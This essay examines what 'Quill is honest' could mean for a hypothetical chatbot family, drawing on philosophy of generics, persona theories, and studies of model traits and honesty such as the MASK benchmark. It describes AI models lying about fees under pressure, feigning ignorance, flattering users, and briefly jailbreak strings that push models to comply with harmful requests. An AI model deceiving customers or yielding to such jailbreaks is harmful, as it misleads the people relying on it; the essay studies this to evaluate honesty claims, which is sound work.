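Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already described chatbots as playing characters, but they doubt that a chatbot settles on a single one. They compare it to a player of twenty questions. A fair player chooses an object at the start. If a chatbot reveals its object and the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one in advance. In the same way, they argue, a chatbot keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and has no true voice behind them.

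On this account, a model can't literally be honest or dishonest. "Quill is honest" could mean that the characters it plays are usually honest, but that is again a claim about frequency. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear how well the picture fits fine-tuned models. The persona selection model describes how fine-tuning makes one character the default, so it is a better guide to a finished product like Quill, though the default may leave many details of the character open.

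Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers reaches his view that a user talks to a conversation thread by ruling out the alternatives. Weights are only numbers and don't compute anything by themselves. A particular machine serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another. The service can also switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to replace the interlocutor. A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation history from the previous step.

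Chalmers says threads have quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has real beliefs. This is useful because honesty depends on what a speaker takes to be false, and a thread can at least quasi-believe that something is false. Congdon objects that an instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs immediately, so they may be poor evidence of anything lasting. A claim about the family also can't take threads as a single subject. Quill has at least as many threads as conversations, so a claim about all of them still needs something like Gen.

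The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting interlocutor in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive steps of the conversation. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, as a pattern that people need in order to predict what comes next. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users who expect a chatbot to refuse a request can both discover that they were wrong, whereas nothing could correct a guess about Wilson's moods.

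This reply assumes that to have a mind is to be predictable in the right way, which Keeling and Street don't try to prove. They also hold that a character is only potential until a conversation brings it out. A developer who calls an unused version of Quill honest would then be describing a character that doesn't exist yet.

### The possible subjects of the claim

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that people use "large language model" both for the bare model and for the system built around it. "Quill" can refer to even more things, so the truth of "Quill is honest" depends on which one the speaker means.

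Suppose the developer sells Quill with a filter that blocks many lies. The product is honest in 91.9% of its conversations, but would be honest in only 70% without the filter. A broadband company instructs one instance to play Max, a salesman who denies that there is a cancellation fee. Max lies about the fee, and the filter fails to block the lie.

| Subject | What it means to call it honest | Verdict in this case |
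|---|---|---|
| The weights | Systems that run on them tend to be honest | Doubtful, at 70% without the filter |
| The deployed product | The model tends to be honest with the developer's instructions and safeguards in place | Plausible, at 91.9% |
| The instance | This running copy is honest with the people it deals with | False, since it lied about the fee |
| The character | The character that training produced is honest | Possibly true, if Max is a different character |

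Even the entry for the weights applies only when somebody is using them for dialogue. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, but left out the usual dialogue format, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. Asking whether that output was honest would make little sense.

A product can also mislead people even when every character it plays is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might play Alice, who knows but pretends not to. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever somebody mentions those Olympics. In that case Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so no character has lied, but the user still gets a false idea of what the system can tell her. A buyer therefore has good reason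 to ask about the product, even if the character is more useful for predicting what Quill will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### A lapse or a different character

If "Quill" names a character, an apparently dishonest conversation could be a lapse by that character, the work of a different one, or a mistake. The first step is to rule out a mistake, which Shanahan and colleagues suggest doing by generating the reply many times. The replies will vary widely if the model is making things up, but will repeat the same falsehood if it has learned something false. A deceptive character may be consistent too, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. Their example is a dishonest car dealer who lies about a car's age to one buyer and about its mileage to another, depending on which fact each buyer lacks. A tester can expose the dealer by playing both buyers, and could test Quill the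 same way by asking about the fee twice, once as a customer who has read the contract and once as one who hasn't.

Once she has established that Quill lied, she can look at what else changed. If Quill wrote in its usual manner and still refused the requests it normally refuses, a lapse is the simpler explanation. If it also took a new name, boasted about fooling customers and agreed to everything, a different character is more likely. The case of Alice and Bob allows a more precise test. While the model is denying that it knows about the Olympics, the tester can ask about other events from 2022, which Alice would know about and Bob wouldn't.

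Measurements inside the model could help too. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far a model is behaving as the Assistant, which they called the "Assistant Axis". Some conversations, including emotional ones, could move models away from the Assistant's end, and their behaviour became less like the Assistant's. If Quill's activity moved sharply away from that end just before a lie, this would be some evidence that another character had taken over. If it stayed where it was, a lapse by the same character would be more likely. But it isn't clear how far the activity has to move before it counts as a different character.

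The speed of the change may matter as well. Keeling and Street think that a character can drift gradually and still be the same one, as a child remains the same person while growing up. A jailbreak that changes everything at once may instead replace the character. Marks and colleagues explain some jailbreaks differently. Certain strings of apparent gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, and they suspect that these strings exploit faults in the model. The model would then still be portraying the Assistant, but badly, like a drunk author writing a familiar character. They also describe cases in which no character seems to be speaking. Some models, when asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, eventually produce text that resembles their training data, and a false sentence in that text isn't a lie by anyone.

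Without such evidence, a defender could attribute all 810 of Quill's dishonest conversations to other characters, just as one could call every lie abnormal. If Quill tells its 360 lies under pressure in its usual manner, with no other sign of a change in character, those lies are lapses of Quill's own character.

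## The view that the claim has no fixed meaning outside its context

Sterken (2015), in *Generics in Context*, argues that generics do not share a rate, a standard of normality, a basic way of thinking or any other common element of the kind that the views described so far look for. On her account, the unpronounced element Gen works much like the word "that", whose reference depends on the context in which it is used. Nobody can therefore tell what "Quill is honest" asserts without knowing who said it, to whom and why.

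### Strength and domain

An adverb like "always" has a fixed strength (every case) and a fixed domain (actual cases), but Gen has neither. If a parent teaching a small child what cats are like says "cats are black", it sounds like a false claim about all cats. The same sentence sounds like a true claim about some cats when a pupil says it in answer to a teacher who asks what colours cats are. The domain can change too. "Humans kill themselves" is an acceptable answer when someone asks how humans differ from monkeys, but it clearly isn't about what normal humans do.

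This doesn't mean that speakers can mean whatever they like. Sterken borrows a rule from the philosopher Jeffrey King, on which Gen expresses a generalisation g if

1. the speaker intends g, and
2. a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer, who knows the common ground of the conversation, would know that the speaker intends g.

A parent who privately meant "some cats" would satisfy only the first condition.

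Nickel explains some shifts of this kind differently. He thinks "mammals lay eggs" is true in every context and sounds false only when it suggests something false. Sterken replies with the example of a mother teaching her child about mammals. "Mammals lay eggs" would sound false from her, and "mammals give birth to live young" would sound true, yet both sentences should falsely suggest that mammals have only one normal way to reproduce. Nickel could answer that the suggestion is less misleading when it leaves out only a few obscure species, but he would then need to explain why that makes the second sentence sound true and not just less misleading.

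### Three people who call Quill honest

Suppose an advertiser prints "Quill is honest" on a poster. An evaluator writes the same sentence at the end of a report on a test of ordinary customer questions, for which she had set a pass mark of 95%. A father says it to his daughter when she asks whether she can believe what Quill tells her about volcanoes.

| Speaker | Plausible content | Figures | Verdict |
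|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Quill doesn't lie to its customers | 720 lies in 9,900 conversations without a jailbreak | False |
| Evaluator | Quill passed on ordinary questions | 96% against a pass mark of 95% | True |
| Father | Quill will hardly ever try to fool you about this sort of thing | 4 lies in 100 ordinary conversations | True, if "hardly ever" allows for four |

The strong reading of the poster follows one of Sterken's examples. She takes "lottery tickets are losers" as a claim about all tickets in a newspaper advertisement, but as a claim about most of them when someone warns a friend not to waste money. The advertiser may mean that Quill is more honest than its rivals, which is Cohen's relative reading and is true. But a passer-by who sees three words and no mention of a rival can't know that, so the second condition isn't met.

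Whether the evaluator's claim is true depends on her test. If she had pressed the models to mislead and kept the same pass mark, Quill would have scored 60% and the claim would have been false. Readers of the whole report know which test she means, but people who see only her last sentence in a newsletter don't.

The father is a harder case. His daughter may well take him to mean that Quill never lies. If a reasonable hearer in her position would do the same, the generalisation he intends isn't the one she recognises, and no generalisation meets both conditions. He then wouldn't have asserted any definite generalisation, which is a strange result for such an everyday remark. Sterken can soften this result, because she allows a speaker to intend a range of generalisations without settling on one, provided that speaker and hearer roughly coordinate.

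She also borrows a test from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne for whether a sentence's content depends on context. If one person sincerely asserts the sentence, another sincerely denies it, and we still can't report them as disagreeing, its content has changed. A biologist who says that mammals lay eggs too, as birds do, isn't disagreeing with the mother who tells her child that they don't. But if the evaluator had run the harder test and written "Quill isn't honest", many people would probably say that she and the father disagreed about whether Quill is honest. By this test, that is some evidence that the sentence has a more stable meaning than Sterken's account allows, so the account may fit claims about eggs better than claims about character.

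### Sentences that are incomplete

Nguyen, in *The Radical Account of Bare Plural Generics* (2020), goes further and doesn't use Gen. He compares generics to "Ann is ready", which he thinks is neither true nor false unless the speaker has in mind something she is ready for. Likewise, "ravens are black" doesn't express a complete claim on its own, and the speaker's intentions complete it.

In his version of the lottery example, a billionaire is so sure that every ticket loses that he signs a contract to pay a billion dollars to any future winner. When a friend objects, he replies that lottery tickets are losers. He must mean that all of them are, which is false. Quill's developer would be in a similar position if it promised £1,000 to every customer Quill lied to and defended the promise by saying that Quill is honest. At 810 lies in 10,000 conversations, the promise could cost £810,000, so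 saying that Quill is mostly honest would not justify it.

To argue that generics are incomplete, Nguyen asks us to imagine discovering things called zorks and an activity called flibbetting. He has no clear idea whether the truth of "zorks flibbet" would require all zorks to flibbet, or some, or all of them in normal circumstances. But our uncertainty could also come from knowing nothing about zorks. People readily judge whether "ravens are black" is true without being told who said it, though Nguyen could reply that they imagine a typical speaker.

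### Whether the view is too flexible

If context can supply almost any strength, it is hard to explain why some readings never occur. "Tigers don't have stripes" seems false whatever the speaker intends. But if Gen could mean "a few" and a few tigers were born without stripes, a speaker should be able to use it to say something true.

Lee and Nguyen, in *What's Positive and Negative about Generics*, collect other readings that speakers can't get. Nobody can use "barns are red" to mean that not many barns are red, or "prime numbers are odd" to mean that not all of them are, although the second claim would be true. They count this against Sterken's account as it stands, and also against the one that Nguyen had defended on his own. Their remedy is to keep Gen and limit its values, much as "she" limits whom a speaker can refer to. They propose two limits:

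- Gen must be upward monotone, which means that a generalisation about a narrower property also holds for any broader one. If most barns are bright red, then most barns are red. "No" fails, because there could be no bright red barns but plenty of dark red ones.
- Gen must be non-symmetric, which means that exchanging the two terms can change the truth value. Most poodles are dogs, but most dogs aren't poodles. "At least five" fails, because if at least five girls cry, then at least five of those who cry are girls.

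These limits don't solve the problem with the tigers. "A few", in the sense of a small proportion, satisfies both limits, and Lee and Nguyen need it to explain why "mosquitoes transmit malaria" is true. So "tigers don't have stripes" can still mean that a few tigers lack stripes. Sterken can say that no reasonable hearer would understand the sentence that way, but the sentence still sounds wrong when the speaker says beforehand that this is all she means.

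Sterken admits that her account needs more constraints, and thinks the objection shows that more theoretical work is needed. She points out that nobody can fully explain how context fixes the standard for "tall" either. That is fair, but people who call somebody tall can't mean that he is short. Similarly, a developer whose assistant told the truth in one conversation in a hundred couldn't make "it's honest" true by intending "a few". The objection largely doesn't affect the case of Quill, because people do use the disputed readings there, such as "nearly always", "in ordinary use" and "more than its rivals".

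### What people remember

Almotahari, in *Generic Cognition*, thinks that some of Sterken's examples aren't generics. In one, two friends want their party guests' Social Security numbers to add up to an even number, and every Supreme Court justice happens to have an even one. Sterken's informants accept "Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers" in this setting. Almotahari's students and colleagues were more divided, and those who accepted it preferred "all the Supreme Court justices". He concludes that the speaker has left out "all the", whereas a true generic is about the members of a kind as such. By that standard, the evaluator's remark isn't a generic if it concerns only the conversations in her test.

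Almotahari also objects to Sterken's explanation of how children learn generics, which they use by the age of two. Sterken suggests that children have no fixed meaning to learn, and need only generalise and work out what the speaker intends. But a child who takes Gen to mean "all" must understand a claim about all the members of a category, and Almotahari cites evidence that children can't reliably do this until they are about four.

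In his alternative, context affects what a generic means through the fast, automatic thinking that psychologists call System 1. He builds on Leslie's idea that an exception counts against a generic when it has an equally vivid property of its own. "Peacocks have blue tails" usually means blue rather than, say, purple or green, which is true. Among people with a special interest in the females, it can mean blue rather than brown, which is false. The contrast depends on how vivid and memorable the alternatives are to the people talking.

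Suppose most of Quill's lies are compliments on drafts it thinks are bad. Users easily forget these, so "Quill is honest" could count as true. Then a newspaper prints a transcript in which Quill conceals a fee, and everyone remembers it. The same sentence could now be false, although Quill lies no more often than before and nobody has changed what they intend by it. This is a believable account of how opinion changes, but it is less attractive as an account of truth, because a developer could help make the claim true by keeping memorable lies out of the newspapers.

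### Rough statements

Gustafsson (2023), in *Taking truth seriously*, doubts that one theory can cover sentences as varied as generics. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's example "France is hexagonal", which is good enough for a general but not for a geographer. Austin calls it a rough description, neither true nor false. Gustafsson thinks the same of "birds fly", because an ostrich can't fly but is still a perfectly good bird. He counts "Flamingos are capable flyers" as simply true, however, since a flamingo that can't fly is injured, defective or too young.

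He insists that this isn't contextualism, because whether "Birds fly" is true doesn't depend on whether a parent says it to a two-year-old or a zoologist says it. The sentence is equally rough in both cases, but the roughness is acceptable only when the parent says it.

The distinction is useful for a family with several versions. If Quill lied only when a software fault had corrupted its instructions, the exceptions would be like injured flamingos, and "Quill is honest" could be plainly true. If its companion version routinely comforted people with falsehoods, it would be more like the ostrich, because it would be working as its developer had made it. "Quill is honest" would then be rough, and a customer would still have to find out whether it was too rough for her purposes.

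### Retreating to a weaker claim

Suppose a spokesman for Quill's developer tells a room of small-business owners that Quill is honest. One of them shows him a transcript in which Quill lied to her about a fee. He answers that no assistant is perfect, and that he only meant that Quill is more honest than its rivals. That weaker claim is true, since Quill tells about four lies in 100 ordinary conversations, compared with six from a rival. But the difference matters to the owners, because anyone who took him to mean that Quill wouldn't lie to them in ordinary use would have expected no lies.

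On Sterken's account, his intention to make the comparison isn't enough. If neither he nor anything else in the conversation had brought up rivals, a reasonable listener couldn't have known that he meant it. His reply is then a new claim presented as an explanation of the old one.

The spokesman may also have had no exact claim in mind. Bosse (2021), in *Generics: some (non) specifics*, gives the example of a woman who complains that in Aberdeen "seagulls swoop down to steal food". She could mean that most seagulls do it, that normal ones do, or that seagulls do it more than other birds, but she probably hasn't chosen between these. Bosse argues that generics express such unspecific claims by default, and that any of several more specific facts can make them true. If Bosse is right, the spokesman's first statement may have been true because of the comparison, and his fault was letting the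 owners rely on a stronger claim.

The retreat is easy to miss because it doesn't last. Nickel observes that it is odd to answer "what about penguins?" by just repeating "birds fly". Similarly, the spokesman can't just repeat "Quill is honest" to the woman with the transcript, but he can say it to a new audience the next morning. If he does, his clarification has changed very little.

United States law addresses similar retreats. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, said in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* that it generally doesn't pursue "puffing", obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The Commission is stricter about claims that people can check, and requires advertisers to have evidence for them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent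 testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

"Quill told the truth in 98% of our tests" would be a claim of the second sort. "Quill is honest" is harder to place, because it contains no figure but customers may well take it seriously. Under the 1983 statement, if reasonable consumers could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false meaning. So if reasonable customers took the poster to mean that Quill wouldn't lie to them, the developer couldn't defend it by proving that its rivals lie more.

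## Whether model families have stable traits

Quill's developer would need evidence that Quill models have a lasting tendency to be honest to support the claim "Quill is honest." Some critics think no evidence could show this, because words like "honest" don't apply to language models. Others think such words could apply, but doubt that models behave consistently enough.

### The objection to trait words

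In January 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, asked people to stop talking about generative AI as if it were human. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) give the group's reasons in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. They argue that a language model calculates which words are likely to come next and can't understand or intend anything, so headlines about models that lie and cheat are wrong. They would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". They also think talk of chatbots' intentions draws attention away from the companies that should be held responsible for the harm.

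The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (*The Atlantic*, June 2026) that a chatbot is a fictional character. If we ask a model to continue a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it will write plausible lines for both, and nobody will think that it has brought either man back. Chiang says that nothing fundamental changes if the speakers are "a helpful AI chatbot" and "a user", even when a real person types the user's lines. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes a similar position in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), writing that AIs have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations".

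80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects that a mechanical description of a system can't show that it isn't conscious, since one could describe a brain the same way. But people can use trait words without first settling the dispute about consciousness. We can correctly call Iago dishonest without implying that a character in a play is conscious. If Chiang is right that the chatbot is a fictional character, "Quill is honest" could still be true of that character, much as the persona selection model suggests.

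Suleyman's own warning also depends on models having lasting tendencies. He fears that a model trained to think it may be conscious would act as though it were entitled to certain freedoms, and that people would struggle to control it. This fear is about how training affects later behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the model.

The point about responsibility is stronger. We normally blame a lie on the liar, so calling an assistant dishonest might excuse its maker in a way that calling a ladder unsafe doesn't. A reporter who writes that Quill lied about a fee should also say who trained it and who wrote its instructions.

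The objection is harder to answer for honesty than for a trait like terseness. We can count the words in Quill's answers without knowing what it believes, but whether an answer is a lie depends on Quill's beliefs and aims. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper, according to which any empirical discussion of such attributes needs explicit criteria for measuring them. Researchers had already proposed such criteria for character traits.

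### Traits as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits by what a model does, and leave its internal states out. Their definition has three parts:

1. Draw a set of contexts, such as questions, from some distribution d, and record the model's response to each.
2. Apply a measure m, which turns the whole set of contexts and responses into a score. For truthfulness, this could be the percentage of questions that the model answered truthfully. A trait is a particular score s.
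3. Repeat this many times. The model exhibits the trait s consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to s, as measured by the mean squared deviation.

A standard identity divides this deviation into two parts:

E[(m − s)²] = Var(m) + (E[m] − s)²

The first part is how much the scores vary, and the second is how far their average is from s. Suppose we score Quill on batches of 100 conversations drawn at random from its usual mix. The average score is 91.9%, and the scores typically differ from it by about 2.7 percentage points. Quill is therefore quite consistently 91.9% honest. Its scores typically differ from 100% by 8.5 points, almost entirely because their average is too low.

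This makes claims about character precise, but consistency is easy to achieve. A family that lied in half its conversations would have the trait of being 50% honest, with a typical deviation of only 5 points between batches of 100 conversations. With batches of 10,000, the deviation falls to half a point, although the family is no more predictable in any one conversation. The score also depends on the distribution of contexts. If we draw only pressured conversations, the same Quill models consistently score 60%. A trait in this sense always belongs to a model together with a set of inputs, and "Quill is honest" doesn't specify the inputs.

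In one experiment, Ward and colleagues drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to gay and transgender people, scored the hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times for each model. GPT-4 was less hostile than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and its scores varied less. All three are OpenAI models, so in this small comparison both a trait and its consistency changed between versions of one family.

They also offer a behavioural test of intention, which the definition of lying needs. Suppose a user says he is having a heart attack and the model tells him to call an ambulance. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, the model may tell him to take aspirin instead. The model changed its advice once the ambulance was certain to come anyway, so it intended the ambulance to come. We could test Quill the same way. If Quill denies that a contract has a fee, we can rerun the conversation with a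 customer who already believes there is no fee. If Quill then doesn't mention the fee, this is some evidence that the denial was meant to produce the belief. Getting the same result many times would be better evidence, since a model's answers vary by chance.

Traits can also change within a conversation. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if it stays constant throughout a conversation, and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behavior in that conversation. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. If Quill's honesty is reflective, a user who has caught it in one lie has more reason to distrust its next answer than the family's average would suggest.

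### The same dispute about people

Philosophers and psychologists have also long argued about whether people have stable traits. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argues that situations predict conduct better than broad traits such as honesty or compassion. He discusses a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk in another building, on a route that passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

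Doris also draws on a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were honest on one kind of test were only slightly more likely to be honest on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Doris concludes that people mostly have narrow traits, tied to particular situations. For example, a girl may be reliably honest when she marks her own spelling test but still lie to her parents.

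Defenders of broad traits reply that one act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one question is a poor measure of what a student knows. If the average correlation between single tests is r, the standard formula for the correlation between two averages of k tests each is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and k = 20, this gives 4.6/5.37, or about 0.86. So a child's honesty across twenty tests would predict their honesty across twenty more quite well. Situations may not predict single acts much better than traits do. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects in several famous experiments, including the one with the theology students, were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4.

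Quill's figures partly support both sides. Quill's honesty is 36 points lower in pressured conversations than in ordinary ones, while a rival's is 2 points lower than Quill's in ordinary conversations and 15 points lower under pressure. The situation is therefore a better predictor of a single answer than the brand, and Quill's average is not much use to a customer with one question about a fee. The average is useful to a company that will have 100,000 conversations in roughly the usual mix, because it can expect about 3,100 fewer dishonest ones with Quill than with a rival.

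Models are easier to study than schoolchildren in one respect, because researchers can test the same version in the same situation thousands of times and test many versions in identical situations.

### What personality tests measure

One way to look for traits is to give models the tests that psychologists give people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the answers of 56 models (46 open-source and ten proprietary) on a 300-item personality inventory with those of 20,993 people.

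Good inventories include items that point in opposite directions. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who just tends to agree will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias towards one end of the scale, and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for an item that points towards the trait and −1 for one that points away from it. Reversing an item reverses the effect of the trait but not the bias, so comparing the two kinds of item separates the trait from the bias.

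Suppose Quill takes an honesty questionnaire with a five-point scale. Its answers average 4.5 on items like "I tell the truth even when it costs me" and 4.1 on items like "I bend the truth to avoid trouble". The trait estimate is the scale's midpoint, 3, plus half the difference between the two averages, which gives 3.2. The bias estimate is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, which gives 1.3. If the questionnaire had included only the first kind of item, Quill would have scored 4.5 for honesty.

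The 56 models behaved much like this. People who agreed more with one sort of item agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits in the inventory. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. The proprietary models were generally less biased, but as a group they still didn't answer as people do. Meyer and colleagues could also change a model's apparent profile by choosing different items.

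A personality test is therefore very weak evidence that Quill is honest, unless the test balances the two kinds of item. But the study doesn't show that all models behave alike. A model that agrees with nearly any statement about itself may still tell customers the truth about fees.

### Differences that survive the correction

One of the researchers, Dirk Wulff, had found real differences between models two months earlier with another method. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) to rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how moral each word is. Each model rated every word five times on all 14 scales, which produced about 74.9 million ratings. They then divided each rating into parts:

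y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

μ is the average over everything, τ is the part of a word's rating that the models agree on, β is a model's general tendency to rate high or low, and ε is random variation between repetitions. The term that matters here, ι, is how far a model's rating of a particular word departs from what the other terms predict. If one model rates all words as slightly more moral than the other models do, that difference is part of β. If it is also more lenient about "flattery" than its general leniency would predict, the extra leniency is part of ι.

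On average, ι accounted for 16.9% of the variation, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without such differences, ι never accounted for more than 0.033%. A model's departures on 13 scales predicted its departures on the fourteenth between 1.74 and 3.43 times as well as other models' departures did.

This is more consistent with the finding about personality tests than it seems. Meyer and colleagues looked for broad traits that each model would have at a single level, and found mostly bias. Kriegmair and Wulff found that each model has its own pattern of responses to particular words. Doris accepts that people can have similar tendencies. The girl who is honest about spelling tests has a stable tendency, though not a general one. A model could have a stable character of this sort that no single trait word describes well.

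The word ratings support claims about the individual models tested but provide little evidence about families, because a pattern "unique to each model" could differ as much between two versions with the same name as between two companies' products. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the patterns predict what models do outside a rating task, such as whether a model that rates "flattery" leniently is more likely to flatter a customer.

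### What models do when values conflict

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on over 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another. Model families differed systematically in which values they preferred, even where developers had trained them towards similar aims. Disagreement between models was also a sign of possible problems in the specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Models broke these specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most.

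This is better evidence for claims about families than the word ratings are, because it compares one developer's models with another's. But twelve models can't include many versions of each family, and all of them were current at about the same time. The results are reasonable evidence that the families differed in 2025 on questions designed to be difficult, but not that the differences persisted in later versions or appear in ordinary requests, such as for a recipe.

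In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, using 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on whether to take a new job. The sample was split equally across the three models and twenty languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had found in conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5. They grouped these into 339 and had a Claude model mark which of them each conversation expressed. They then looked for values that tended to occur together and obtained four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution, where "execution" means producing a polished result. They adjusted for the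 task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that a model wouldn't seem warm just because users came to it with personal problems.

The two Opus models leaned in opposite directions on three of the four axes. Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference, brevity and execution, and Opus 4.7 towards caution, depth and candor. Both leaned towards rigor, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth. A generalization based on Opus 4.6, such as "Claude is brief", would have been wrong about the next Opus model.

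These differences are small, however. On the first axis, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.33. If each model's positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random conversation with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. So the models have different tendencies, but a user would struggle to tell them apart from one conversation.

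Claude also varied by language. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the variation or how much of it is desirable. Each model's averages give all twenty languages equal weight, so they may not describe how the model behaves in English.

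Anthropic did the measuring itself, and according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, it used one of the three models under study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign the labels. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, and the list of values, taken from Claude 3 and 3.5, may miss some that newer models express. Still, the result doesn't obviously flatter Anthropic, which wants to give its models a consistent character.

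The study supports claims about a version, such as "Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Opus 4.6 on subjective tasks", and claims about these three versions in a particular language. It doesn't measure how honest a model is. Honesty is one of the values at the candid end of the fourth axis, but the labels record whether a response displayed it. A model displays honesty when it admits it may be wrong. If it fixes a spreadsheet without comment, it hasn't displayed honesty, but it hasn't lied to anyone either. A model could also say a lot about its limitations while concealing a fee.

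### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To find out whether a model lies, a tester has to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asks a model about a fact in a way that gives it no reason to lie. It then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether the model contradicts its first answer. Comparing the first answer with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing the two answers measures honesty.

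Suppose a contract does contain a hidden fee, and a tester asks Quill about it neutrally and then under pressure.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fee | There is a fee | Yes | Yes |
| There is a fee | There is no fee | Yes | No |
| There is no fee | There is no fee | No | Yes |
| There is no fee | There is a fee | No | No |

In the last row, Quill might have instructions to scare customers away from a competitor's contract. It tells the customer about a fee that it doesn't think exists, but the fee does exist. An ordinary test of truthfulness would give Quill full marks for this answer and mark it down for the honest mistake in the third row.

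The benchmark has over 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses it to test a way of making models more honest, describes six kinds of pressure. In one, the model's instructions privately give it facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so the tester doesn't need to ask what it believes. In another, the tester checks whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told, which directly tests whether its dishonesty is reflective in Ward and colleagues' sense.

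Some of the other kinds fit the definition of lying less well. In one, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and in another it has to write disinformation. A model that writes a false article on request doesn't mislead the user, although the article may mislead readers. One could call the model dishonest for knowingly helping to deceive people, but then a low score might reflect too much obedience more than a tendency to lie to customers. The method also assumes that the neutral answer is sincere, so a model that concealed the fee both times would pass.

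Ren and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. They tested models available in early 2025, so their scores don't directly measure the assistants people use now. The method could be applied to current models, but it would still measure honesty under pressure. For Quill, the nearest figure would be the 60%, and a developer that reported it as Quill's general rate of honesty would understate how honest Quill is.

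### From one version to the next

Suppose an evaluator randomly samples 10,000 ordinary conversations with Quill 4 and finds that 96% are honest. She can be about 95% confident that the true rate for such conversations is between 95.6% and 96.4%. With 100,000 conversations she could narrow the range further, but she still wouldn't know anything more about Quill 5.

A random sample supports a conclusion about the population from which it came, because every member had a chance of being in it. Conversations with Quill 5 had no such chance, since Quill 5 didn't exist. To get from her result to a claim that covers later versions, she needs a further premise:

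*Later versions of Quill will be about as honest as the tested one, because what made the tested version honest will also shape them.*

We rely on a premise like this about tigers without noticing, and it is safe because cubs inherit their stripes. It is less safe for Quill, because its developer may deliberately change the training. Anthropic says it varies character training a little from one Claude model to the next, along with much else in fine-tuning, and the contrast between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 suggests that such changes can reverse a model's leanings.

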